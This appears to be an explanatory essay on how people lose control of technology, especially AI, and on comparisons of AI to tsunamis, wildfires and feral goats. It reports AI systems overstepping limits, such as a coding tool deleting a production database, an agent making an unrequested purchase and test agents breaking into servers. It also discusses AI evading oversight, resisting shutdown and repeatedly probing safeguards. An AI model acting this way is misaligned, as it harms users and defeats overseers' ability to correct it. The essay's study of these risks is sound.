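# Gradual and Sudden Loss of Human Control over Technology, and the Comparison of AI to a Force of Nature

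## What does it mean to lose control of a technology?

People lose control of a technology when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system, or the outcomes that depend on it. This can happen in a second, as when a car spins on ice, or over decades, as when a society hands one kind of decision after another to machines and forgets how to make them itself. Engineers in different fields use "loss of control" to mean different things, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) collects several of these meanings. In car safety, it refers to a rotation that carries the vehicle off the driver's intended path, and in aviation, to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path. In nuclear power, it can refer to a runaway chain reaction like the one at Chernobyl or to a mislaid radioactive source.

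Most current writing on loss of control over technology concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility in the early days of computing, and lawmakers have since taken it up. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI models must report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, lists it as a systemic risk that developers must assess. In public debate, people often compare AI to a tsunami, a wildfire or a storm that they can at best prepare for. Whether such comparisons hold depends on what it means to control a technology, and many people who use the word "control" don't define it.

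### The control loop

Staying in control of anything requires repeating a cycle called the control loop: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, intervening, and sensing again to find out what the intervention did. A driver on an icy road, for example, sees the surface shine ahead and feels the steering go light. She decides to slow down and eases off the accelerator, then looks again because the car's speed has changed and the road has begun to bend. The idea of the control loop comes from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation in machines and living things that Wiener founded in the 1940s, and versions of it appear under other names in management and military doctrine.

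Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even long treatments of losing control rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve those goals reliably. This definition excludes travelling faster than light, which nobody can plausibly do; winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably; and the sunrise, which comes whether or not anyone acts.

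Chin and colleagues' definition is unusually wide. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science by an international panel of experts, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. Safety engineers think of control as keeping a system within its safety constraints, and Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply their methods to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. Both approaches start from the system, whereas Chin and colleagues start from what somebody wants, so they can describe a teacher, a firm or a government as being in control. The drawback is that any failure to reach a goal reliably, even a broken thermostat, counts as some loss of control, so they need a separate scale to distinguish trivial cases from grave ones.

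### What control requires

Chin and colleagues name four things that anyone in control must have: the ability to set goals and change them, a working control loop, requisite variety, and subsystems whose goals fit the overall goal.

Goal-setting fails outright when a deadlocked parliament cannot pass anything, and less visibly when someone cannot give up a goal. For example, a traveller who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport can keep the holiday by changing route or booking a later flight, but may miss the flight and lose the holiday by insisting on the original route.

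The control loop can break at any stage. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, making their readings unreliable, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. When an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path, so the failure was in the decision stage. Interventions can fail because equipment breaks, as when brakes give out, or because they are made in the wrong place. France's Maginot Line worked as intended where it stood, but in 1940 the German army went around it through Belgium.

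In 1956 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby argued that a regulator needs enough possible responses to meet the disturbances its surroundings can produce, a requirement he called requisite variety. Suppose the surroundings can produce 12 disturbances, the regulator has 4 responses, and no response gives the same result against two different disturbances. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of possible results below 12 ÷ 4 = 3. It would need 12 responses to always reach the same acceptable result.

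Control also depends on strength and speed. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks variety in power, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year lacks variety in time. Numbers matter too, since a thousand missiles at once can defeat a system that could shoot down any one of them. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, because people often have a capacity that they have arranged not to use. In 2014, for example, the Swiss air force flew only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours.

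Alignment of subsystems fails when the parts pursue something other than the goal of the whole. If a truck driver steals his cargo, the delivery company has lost control of the delivery even though the driver still controls the truck. This can also happen without dishonesty. Two booksellers on Amazon once used pricing programs that reacted to each other and drove the price of one book above $23 million, too high for either to sell it. Tighter rules reduce this kind of trouble, but they also reduce the variety of responses available to the parts. If a company dictates every turn its drivers take, they cannot get around a closed road.

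An accident rarely fits under just one of these headings. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, which looks like insufficient variety. But engineers had warned of the danger, and NASA was under pressure to fly 24 missions a year, which suggests that the goal of launching often conflicted with the goal of launching safely. The four requirements are therefore more useful as questions to ask about each accident than as categories for sorting accidents.

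### The machine and the outcome

People can lose control of a machine without losing control of what they care about, and the reverse can also happen. If one truck skids off the road, the company can send a replacement and still deliver the goods. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments open to the sea, but the iceberg opened five, and the crew lost the ship. Even then, Chin and colleagues point out, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have brought the passengers to New York, though late. Most of the people aboard died because they had no adequate fallback when the ship was lost.

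The reverse case is easier to overlook. Courts can be overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence, and research journals by fake submissions, while every AI system involved does exactly what its user asked. No system has escaped or gained control, but the court can no longer reliably find out what happened. Barrett and colleagues make the same point about engineering, writing that risk can arise in a control system "even when every component is behaving exactly as intended".

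How people define loss of control affects what they look for. The European code of practice, for example, defines the risk as people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A government could keep all three abilities over every model on the market and its courts could still stop working.

### Active and passive loss

With AI, there is also the question of whether the system works against the people overseeing it. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that undermine oversight, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss, people stop exercising oversight. They may stop because the system's decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to check, or because they trust the system and have no duty to check it. Psychologists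 have documented many cases of people going along too readily with automated recommendations, a tendency known as automation bias. Competition also discourages oversight, since a firm that pauses to review each decision may fall behind one that does not.

Research has concentrated on active loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and discusses some passive ones under human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out passive loss. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both "passively ceding control" and active subversion as loss of control. Much of the testing therefore does not cover theses such as gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy,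 culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, because the loss they describe is largely passive.

Active loss also differs from misalignment, which is an AI system's tendency to pursue aims its developers or users did not intend. Uuk and colleagues note that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that good enough safeguards may also keep a misaligned system under control.

### How bad a loss can be

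Stix and colleagues set out to grade losses of control by severity (how many people suffer and how much) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost, and from these they drew three grades.

A *deviation* causes limited harm and is easy to contain. One AI coding tool deleted a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that carries out tasks on the web, bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control. They set the upper limit for deviations at about $1.4 billion in damage, an inflation-adjusted US government threshold for national-level events.

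*Bounded loss* is severe and hard to contain, but people can eventually contain it. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this category. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports can barely operate, and recovery continues long after people take the machines offline. *Strict loss* is permanent and total, and all four scenarios in this category end in human extinction.

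The grades are useful mainly because they separate incidents such as a deleted database from human extinction, but the measurement behind them is rougher. Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for severity and for persistence, so every scenario on their chart rises on both scales together, which leaves no natural place for harms that are permanent but mild. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, as the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* observes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead classifies scenarios by recovery, separating those in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. It treats extinction as only one possible outcome when recovery is impossible.

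### Sudden and gradual loss

Writers on AI also sort losses by speed. Barrett and colleagues found accounts ranging from an instantaneous takeover, termed "decisive", to a process lasting years, termed "accumulative". Duration alone is a poor guide to the difference, because people's ability to intervene depends on how the pace of the loss compares with their response time. Response time is the time from a harmful change to an effective human correction, including the time it takes to notice. A loss is sudden if it is over before people can respond, and gradual if it happens in many small steps that people had time to correct but didn't.

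A driver on an icy road can lose control suddenly or gradually. Suppose she is travelling at 90 kilometres an hour and needs a second and a half to correct a slip. She will travel 37.5 metres before her steering has any effect. If the slide puts her in the ditch within one second, the loss of control is sudden, because she has no time to correct it. But if her tyres had been wearing smooth for three winters, that loss of grip was gradual, and she needed no quick reflexes to prevent it because she could have changed the tyres on any morning in those years.

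By this measure, a loss of control that takes three years can be sudden if a legislature needs five to notice the change, pass a law and enforce it, and one that takes twenty minutes can be gradual if an operator sits beside the switch the whole time. The same event can also be sudden for one person and gradual for another. The 5.6 seconds in Tempe would be ample for a driver watching the road, but perhaps too short for someone who had come to rely on the automation and first had to look up. Passive loss of control therefore lengthens response time, because people who have stopped checking are slow to notice problems.

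Loss of control can be sudden or gradual whether it is active or passive. An AI system could weaken its oversight a little at a time over months, and people could hand a whole class of decisions to software in a week. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, worries people largely because it might leave them less time to respond without helping them respond faster. Noticing a problem, deciding what to do and acting can also take different amounts of time.

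A gradual loss of control is hard to date. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because nobody may be able to identify the moment it happened, least of all in advance. They suggest that society might already be on a path towards a serious loss whose damage has not yet appeared. This claim is hard to refute, so it should carry little weight until someone can identify specific steps that people could have responded to but did not.

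### Whether people ever had control

The computer scientist Edward A. Lee argues in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) that technology evolves in a Darwinian process, with humans supplying the mutations, rather than being designed from the top down. People therefore have much less control over the results than they think. In *Are We In Control?* (2024) he adds that technology and society evolve together, so even making every deliberate design decision ethically would give little assurance against bad outcomes. Some people conclude that humanity cannot lose control it never had. Chin and colleagues also discuss a more radical version by Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only perturb a complex social system and that controlling one is a fantasy.

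Chin and colleagues reply that control is never absolute, and that it exists at some levels but not others. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without steering each sheep. A delivery company gets most of its parcels delivered by setting routes and paying bonuses, without steering any truck. Watson and Brezovec recommend replacing control with watching how a system works and shaping the conditions around it, but this is itself close to a control loop.

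Control over a single system also comes in degrees. Uuk and colleagues borrow a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that runs from literal obedience, through systems that interpret what a person probably meant, to full delegation, where a system acts on its own view of what people would approve. Each step along the scale gives people less say over how the system behaves. But even a machine that follows every instruction literally can do harm that nobody wanted.

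Lee's argument is strong against the idea that humanity steers technology as a whole. But his phrase "much less control than we think" implies that people have some control, and his argument doesn't rule out control over particular things. A manufacturer can recall a model of car, although nobody decided that the world should have a billion cars and nobody could now recall them all. Anyone who says that people are losing control of AI has to say which people, and what they are losing control of. People may never have had much control over the general course of AI, but a company can shut down its own model today and a court can tell real evidence from fake, and they can lose those abilities.

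## What is claimed when AI is compared to a force of nature?

People who compare AI to a tsunami or a wildfire often mean only that it is arriving quickly or that it will do a lot of damage. But the comparison also seems to imply that there is no control to lose, since nobody can switch off a storm. AI differs in this respect, because a company can switch off its own model. The comparison therefore implies several claims, and some can be true while others are false.

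### Waves, water and fire

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath on the podcast *WTF Is* that AI was close to human-level intelligence and that society hadn't noticed. "It's as if this tsunami is coming at us," he said, and people were explaining it away as a trick of the light (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

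Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, had already used the image on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2025, when he spoke of a "supersonic tsunami" that could soon wipe out desk jobs, as Alleyne (2025) reports in *Elon Musk Predicts AI ‘Tsunami’ Will Purge Desk Jobs*. Neither man was offering a theory of control, but the difference between their waves matters for one, because people can see Amodei's in time to act and may still not, while Musk's would arrive before anyone heard it.

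Waves were a popular image before that. Mustafa Suleyman, who now leads Microsoft's AI business, called his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. Softky (2026), in *No Guardrails in the Ocean, No Safeguards for AI*, compares AI to an ocean, where a guardrail is no use because the water goes around it. In AI, "guardrails" are the training, filters and rules that companies add to keep a model from doing harm, and Softky thinks they aren't working.

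People who fear that AI could take over the world sometimes compare it to a wildfire. Heat stands for intelligence, fuel for the opportunities an AI system could exploit, and sparks for its escape. They use this comparison instead of stories in which a brilliant AI system secretly builds a weapon and kills everyone, because those stories make listeners imagine an evil scientist, whereas a fire burns houses without hating anyone. A fire also burns many houses at once, and an AI system might likewise exploit every security hole it could find at the same time, while a human hacker would have to exploit them one by one.

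Comparing AI to nuclear weapons only partly compares it to nature. Although atoms split according to the laws of physics, people built the Hiroshima bomb and decided to drop it. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) fears that even an AI disaster of that kind would not unite humanity against a danger it has created.

Comparisons with natural disasters can also be used to reassure people about AI. A September 2026 article in UnHerd cited humanity's survival of past catastrophes, including earthquakes, floods, volcanoes and ice ages, as a reason to think it would survive superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

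### How common these images are

*Metaphors for AI*, the Making Science Public blog's survey of dozens of recent studies, found that the media repeatedly portray AI as a human being, an animal or a natural force.

Comparisons to forces of nature are much rarer in policy debate, at least in *AI is Like…*, a collection of 55 analogies that the legal scholar Matthijs Maas published with the Institute for Law & AI in 2023. It sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its side effects. The list contains no storm, flood or wave. Evolution appears among the descriptions of how AI works, and fire among those of its uses. But fire is listed with electricity and the internal combustion engine, as something people put to work everywhere, which is nearly the opposite of what a wildfire suggests. Maas did not mean the list to be complete,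 and he compiled it before Amodei and Musk spoke of tsunamis.

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected metaphors for AI from the American public. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited 12,933 people through the online platform Prolific, about a thousand in each of the twelve months when they could collect data. Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like ..." with the best metaphor for how AI works. The researchers blocked pasting and removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, leaving 11,790 valid metaphors. Software grouped answers with similar meanings into 50 clusters, and the researchers merged these by hand into 20 dominant metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief and a god. About a tenth of the answers fitted none of the 20.

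They also measured how human each metaphor made AI sound. A language model estimated how likely "he" or "she" was, compared with "it", to replace "AI" in the sentence. "AI is a teacher" scores as human because "he is a teacher" is much more natural than "it is a teacher". Over the period, the human-likeness of people's metaphors rose by 34 percent and their warmth by 41 percent. Together with the dominant metaphors, these impressions explained about 21 percent of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18 percent of the variation in their willingness to use it. The best predictors among the metaphors were god, brain and thief, and people who chose "thief" trusted AI less.

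The public seems to be moving towards picturing AI as somebody, while some of the industry's best-known leaders compare it to a force of nature. The wording of the question probably explains part of this difference. Cheng and colleagues asked how AI works, and "a tsunami" is a poor answer to that. Amodei and Musk were talking about what AI will do to society when it arrives, where the comparison makes more sense.

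### Whether anyone can stop AI, and who answers for it

A person who describes AI as a natural force may be claiming any of five things: that nobody can stop it from arriving, that it is indifferent to people, that it spreads without instruction, that it overwhelms defences, and that nobody is responsible for it. Few natural forces fit all five claims. For example, a tsunami does not spread from house to house as fire does, and a person can be responsible for starting a forest fire.

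Most tsunamis start with an earthquake under the sea, and people on the shore have no control over whether the wave comes. An AI model is built only as long as an organisation pays for the work. The organisation has to buy or rent computer chips, house them in data centres, supply them with electricity and gather enormous amounts of data. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Staff train it further towards the behaviour they want, and managers decide when to release it.

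The historian Jill Lepore told Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, that the spread of data centres is making people more aware of the technology's physical infrastructure, and that there is still time to change course. Angelo describes a handful of laboratories in the United States and China as dominating development, so few organisations would have to change course. According to Reuters' *Ten days that changed course of AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all called in September for slower development, so they presumably think that someone could slow it. Alexander Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Farrar, in *Harvard Expert* (2026), that governments should not passively accept AI as inevitable. Whether rival companies and states could agree to stop is a harder question, but still a political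 one.

For some people the tsunami is still a fair description. A translator in Lisbon did not decide to build AI and cannot stop it, and neither can the government of a small country with no AI industry. Both can only prepare, as a coastal town does. The phrase "coming at us" is odder from someone who runs one of the companies building AI. In *Anthropic CEO Warns of "Tsunami" on Horizon*, Landymore objects that if a tsunami is coming, Anthropic "has a major hand in it". Landymore also thinks that dire forecasts from AI executives encourage fatalism, because they make further progress sound certain.

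In Amodei's defence, he was complaining that people had not acted on the risks, which suggests he is not a fatalist. He also said in the same interview that he was uncomfortable with how much power a few companies had gained "almost overnight, almost by accident". But people can undo an accident of this kind, unlike an earthquake, for instance by breaking up the companies or regulating them.

Unlike a tsunami, AI has makers who can be sued. Softky cites the many lawsuits alleging harm from AI systems as evidence that the safeguards have failed. They are weak evidence of that, because a lawsuit shows only that someone alleges harm. They are better evidence that the public already holds the makers responsible.

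It is difficult to assign responsibility for harm caused by AI because developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line and often can't predict it. The harm may also involve several parties, such as the developer, a business that installed the model and a user who gave it a bad instruction, but all of them are people or organisations.

Describing AI as a force of nature leaves out the people responsible for it. Describing it as a person can also hide responsibility, by assigning it to something that can't be held accountable. Making Science Public notes that calling a model's false statements "hallucinations" shifts blame from the developers to the model. The survey also covers a radiology study in which Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch argue that words such as "assistant" and "ally" let responsibility shift away from the doctor, while "tool" keeps it with the doctor.

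### Spreading without instruction

AI has mostly spread through a very large number of human decisions, unlike a fire, which needs none once it has started. Businesses bought subscriptions, schools changed their rules and individuals downloaded apps. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. They are objecting to treating AI as a separate species, not claiming that its effects will be small. Electricity is a useful comparison because it is a natural force, yet it reached people's houses only through wires that companies ran to them.

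A fire also burns whatever fuel is around it, whereas a large AI model needs expensive hardware and someone to pay for electricity. A model whose weights are public is more like a fire because its makers can't recall the copies, but a person usually still makes each copy and finds a machine to run it on.

*A fear of AI has overshadowed wars in the US* (Babel, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to, and they kept going until Hugging Face's staff blocked them. Those agents still depended on computers that OpenAI was paying for and could turn off. An AI system that could earn money or steal enough computing power to run itself would be much more like a fire.

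### Hurricanes and nations

A storm is indifferent in two senses. It can't respond to anything people say, and it has no concern for them. AI systems do respond, since what a chatbot does depends on what its user types, and developers train it on human writing and on human judgements of its answers. It is much less clear whether AI systems have anything like concern for people. The fire comparison is about a system that pursues some goal and uses whatever helps, including things people need. Such a system might be polite until people got in its way, so the warmth that Americans increasingly see in AI is little evidence against the danger.

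*You Can't Align a Hurricane* bases an argument about safety on the fact that AI can respond. According to the essay, people can only predict and contain a hurricane, by tracking it, modelling its path, building walls and evacuating the coast. A powerful nation can recognise rules, respond to reasons and change what it is doing, so other countries can also make agreements with it, hold it responsible when it breaks them and adjust their response to how serious the breach was. The essay calls this coordination "alignment", a broader use of the word than the usual one of giving an AI system the aims its makers intended.

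If a hurricane is three days from a city, the mayor needs a forecast and enough buses for an evacuation. If a neighbouring state is moving troops towards the border, a telephone call might end the crisis, but the neighbour could also lie during the call or move its troops to a road the city has left undefended. The essay accepts that agency brings the political dangers of resistance, deception and defection. It still treats these as preferable to physical dangers, because people can respond to political dangers with negotiation and pressure.

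The essay also argues that relying on containment alone works less well as AI becomes more powerful. Containment becomes more expensive and more likely to fail suddenly, and once it fails, people have only crude responses left, such as shutting the AI off. If AI stays like a hurricane while its power grows, safety depends on whether prediction and containment can keep up with it.

This argument depends on AI systems really responding to reasons, and the evidence for that is mixed. A system that follows a rule in most conversations may be recognising the rule, or it may have learned to produce text that looks like compliance and may stop complying when conditions change. Unlike a hurricane, the coding tool could read its user's instruction to change nothing, but it still deleted a company's database.

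Power also matters, because nations keep many of their agreements when other nations can reward them for it or punish them if they don't. People could not do the same with an AI system far more capable than they are, so they would have to rely on the system's own wish to keep an agreement. The comparison with a nation is therefore most encouraging for AI systems that people could also contain.

### The storm and the sea wall

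Sea walls keep out most storms, although the image of water going around every barrier makes defence look hopeless. Engineers can estimate how often a wall will fail. If a surge higher than the wall comes once in a hundred years on average, the chance of a flood is 1 percent in any year and 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent, over 30 years. A town that finds this risk unacceptable can build a higher wall.

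The calculation assumes that the wall has no effect on the storms. Storms may get stronger as the climate warms, but not because a town has built a wall, and they don't search the wall for weak points. An AI system might search a safeguard for weak points, changing its approach when an attempt failed. Even without any learning, if a safeguard stops 999 attempts in 1,000, a system that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. A system that learned from its failures would have a higher chance.

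Training can produce the same effect without any plan on the system's part. If developers reward a model for completing tasks, and getting around a restriction is sometimes the quickest way to do so, training reinforces getting around restrictions. Users have started to report this kind of behaviour. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) describes a British-funded project that logged more than 300 reported cases of AI systems escaping their users' control in July 2026. The count relies on posts on X, so it partly measures how much people are posting.

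Adaptation also weakens UnHerd's reassurance that humanity survived earthquakes and ice ages, since neither adapted to people's defenses. Disease is a better precedent, because bacteria evolve resistance to drugs. People have survived disease too, partly because they can usually invent drugs faster than a plague can kill everyone. The question is whether defenders can adapt quickly enough. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, is pessimistic about this, and Garton Ash quotes him as expecting disaster as soon as AI begins to evolve.

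### Feral technology

*Is AI becoming feral?* (Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, 2026) compares AI to a different kind of natural force, the goats that sailors left on islands. These were farm animals that escaped, ate the vegetation and ruined the islands. The paper defines feral as something originally tame that slips out of control and becomes "worse than wild".

The main historical example is printing. Johannes Gutenberg wanted to replace handwritten books and is best remembered for printing a Latin Bible. Within a few decades printers could produce cheap pamphlets, which Martin Luther used to spread his attack on the Church. Luther and other reformers, such as England's William Tyndale, translated the Bible into languages that ordinary people could read. Religious reform then contributed to political revolt. Printing had gone beyond the purposes of its early users, who could neither predict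 nor contain the results. The English state later gained some control over it when King James I commissioned a common English Bible under royal and church supervision.

Their other case is the telegraph, which destabilised the system around it. The telegraph spread along the railways in the 1840s and crossed the Atlantic within about twenty years. Finance became international, and the cycle of speculation and collapse became worldwide.

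People bred the feral goat and brought it to the island, so this image, unlike the storm, does not suggest that the animal's arrival was inevitable or that nobody was responsible. It also allows for adaptation, since goats breed and learn where to hide, and it leaves room for recovery. Ravetz and colleagues say that catastrophe is not inevitable, and that people who recognise the problem early may be able to stop or soften it.

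They also warn that trying to regain control can make things worse. A hurried patch to an AI system might move the bad behaviour to places where fewer people are looking. Running more of the usual tests might increase confidence while missing what happens when AI agents interact with markets and institutions. They recommend treating weak signals as possible evidence, bringing critics into the discussion, rehearsing scenarios outside the usual risk models, and choosing interventions that people can monitor and reverse.

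Printing is a weaker example than goats. Presses never escaped, and people operated each one for their own purposes. Only the outcome got out of control, and only from some people's point of view. The bishops who lost their hold on scripture might well have called printing feral, but Tyndale, who wanted a ploughboy to know the Bible better than a scholar did, had less reason to. AI could go feral as printing did, through millions of users who each do what they like with it, or as goats did, by escaping. Tighter rules for users would help with the first but do very little about the second.

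## Is the advance of AI beyond anyone's choice?

Any of the few organisations that build the most advanced AI systems could stop. People inside the laboratories often answer that stopping would achieve nothing, because somebody else would build the same system less responsibly. The journalist Garrison Lovely reports this reasoning, and argues against it, in his newsletter Obsolete. If the reasoning is right, the comparison with a storm is better than it looks, because nobody could keep AI from coming even though people make every part of it.

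The claim that the advance of AI is beyond anyone's choice is a version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. This view is much older than AI. Its critics have long asked how a technology could force anyone to do anything, and its better versions are attempts to answer that question.

### Technology with a logic of its own

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul held one of the strongest versions of the view that technology advances beyond anyone's choice. In *The Technological Society*, which appeared in French in 1954, he wrote about "technique", by which he meant any method people adopt for its efficiency, whether or not it involves a machine, such as an assembly line or an advertising campaign. Ellul thought that technique had become autonomous and had created "an omnivorous world which obeys its own laws". Each success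 brings problems that seem to need more technique. Cars fill the streets, so cities install traffic lights and then build ring roads, and soon drivers need software to avoid the jams on the ring roads. Nobody orders people to take these steps, but Ellul thought they choose under pressure that always favours the efficient method.

Political scientists usually ask who governs, but the American political theorist Langdon Winner asked what governs in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He wanted to know whether there are "conditions, constraints, necessities, requirements, or imperatives" that decide how an advanced society operates, whoever holds office (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, 2018). Winner also described "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio explains as people adjusting their ends to suit the technical means they have. For example, a school that buys a machine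 for marking multiple-choice tests may come to value whatever those tests can measure.

Later historians and sociologists studied how particular technologies developed and found people making decisions. Early bicycles, for example, came in several competing designs, and nobody at the time could be sure which would win. These scholars, the social constructivists, came to use "determinist" as an insult. Winner also rejected crude determinism. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, he called it naive to think that technology develops only from an internal dynamic, but he thought it was also a mistake to look only at the society around a machine and ignore the machine.

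### When people can still choose

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, took a middle position that he called technological momentum. People can shape a young system fairly easily. As it grows, its owners invest in it, workers train for it and customers arrange their lives around it, so changing it gets harder. In American cities that spread out on the assumption that everyone drives, for example, residents can't easily get a dense, walkable centre even if they want one.

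In 1980 David Collingridge described the trap this creates, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. A town council in 1910 could have kept cars off most of its streets with a by-law, but it could not have foreseen the suburbs. By 1970 the council could see the suburbs but had no cheap way to undo them. In terms of the control loop, sensing fails while the technology is new, and intervention fails once it is established. Winner made the point about timing in the same year, writing that "the original flexibility vanishes" once equipment, investment and habit have fixed the first choices (quoted in Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*).

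Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse, and Ravetz and colleagues recommend the same for feral technology. This is good advice for a single decision-maker, but it is harder to follow when a less cautious rival is making the same decision.

Momentum can also be overstated. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that many supposed forks in the road were not real. Some people think electric cars could have won a century ago if investors had backed them, but Dafoe suspects that in most such cases the losing option was worse at the time. He also notes that the main ideas behind neural networks, the kind of program that most AI now uses, existed long before they were useful, because computing was too expensive. Once it became cheap enough for a PhD student to experiment,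 someone was bound to make them work. On this view, a technology is likely to arrive within a certain window, and individuals have little influence over that window.

### What competition does to choice

Constructivists are good at explaining decisions, but no one seems to have decided on some large patterns. For decades, engineers fitted more transistors onto a chip at such a steady rate that people could predict the next few years by extending the trend line. Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war paths of economic growth within about a decade of their devastation. Dafoe compares the scholars who study such patterns to someone who notices that the sea is highest when the moon is overhead. Researchers who study how wind and falling stones make waves might wrongly dismiss this "Moon determinism" because nobody can explain how the moon moves the water.

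Dafoe proposes that the missing mechanism is competition. An old line in the history of technology holds that technology only opens a door and forces nobody to do anything. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This often happens without anyone losing a war, because governments imagine what a stronger neighbour could do and act before it happens, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane.

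Dafoe's main example is Japan. In the seventeenth century the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled the country for about 250 years, brought gunmaking under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. The Japanese kept old matchlock guns throughout, so Dafoe goes too far in saying they lost the technology, but they did fall far behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would return with more ships for an answer to American demands. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan had made a real choice, but it lasted only as long as the sea and the indifference of stronger countries protected it.

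*Technological Change and the International System*, an article about how states adopt inventions from abroad, supports part of this account. It finds that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption, because they fear becoming vulnerable. Fear of invasion probably explains less today, because few countries expect one. Britain, for example, has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so it probably doesn't design its cities with a French invasion in mind. Dafoe accepts that military competition has weakened, but he points out that politicians can still win arguments by warning that a rival will get ahead.

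A simple game shows how free choices can produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race to build powerful AI or hold back. The first number in each pair is what country A gets, and the second is what country B gets.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Each government can truthfully tell its citizens that it had no good alternative.

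People can change this result by changing the payoffs. Suppose an inspectorate can punish a country that races, and let F be the expected punishment, meaning the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. Racing against a country that holds back now brings 4 − F, so holding back is better if F is more than 1. Racing against another racer brings 2 − F, so holding back is better if F is more than 2. If F is between 1 and 2, each country wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, so with the same technology and the same penalties, both could end up racing or both could end up holding back.

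Countries also deal with each other repeatedly, so the threat of retaliation can partly replace inspections. Suppose that both agree to hold back, that each would race permanently if it caught the other racing, and that each values next year's result at 90 percent of this year's. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 a year forever, which adds up to 30. A country that cheats gets 4 a year until the other notices and responds, and 2 a year after that. Cheating is then worth about 29.4 if the response takes six years and about 30.4 if it takes seven, so it is the better choice only if the response takes seven years or more. If racing alone is worth 7 a year instead of 4, cheating is the better choice once the response takes three years. An agreement on a more decisive technology therefore needs a faster response to hold.

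The game assumes that governments weigh their options, but Dafoe's mechanism would work even if none of them did. If one of ten equal companies adopts a new technology and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other nine refuse it and grow by 2 percent, then after 30 years the adopter is about 17.4 times its original size and each of the others about 1.8 times. The adopter then has about 52 percent of the market, so more than half the industry uses the technology even though the other nine companies never changed their minds.

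### The modern case for inevitability

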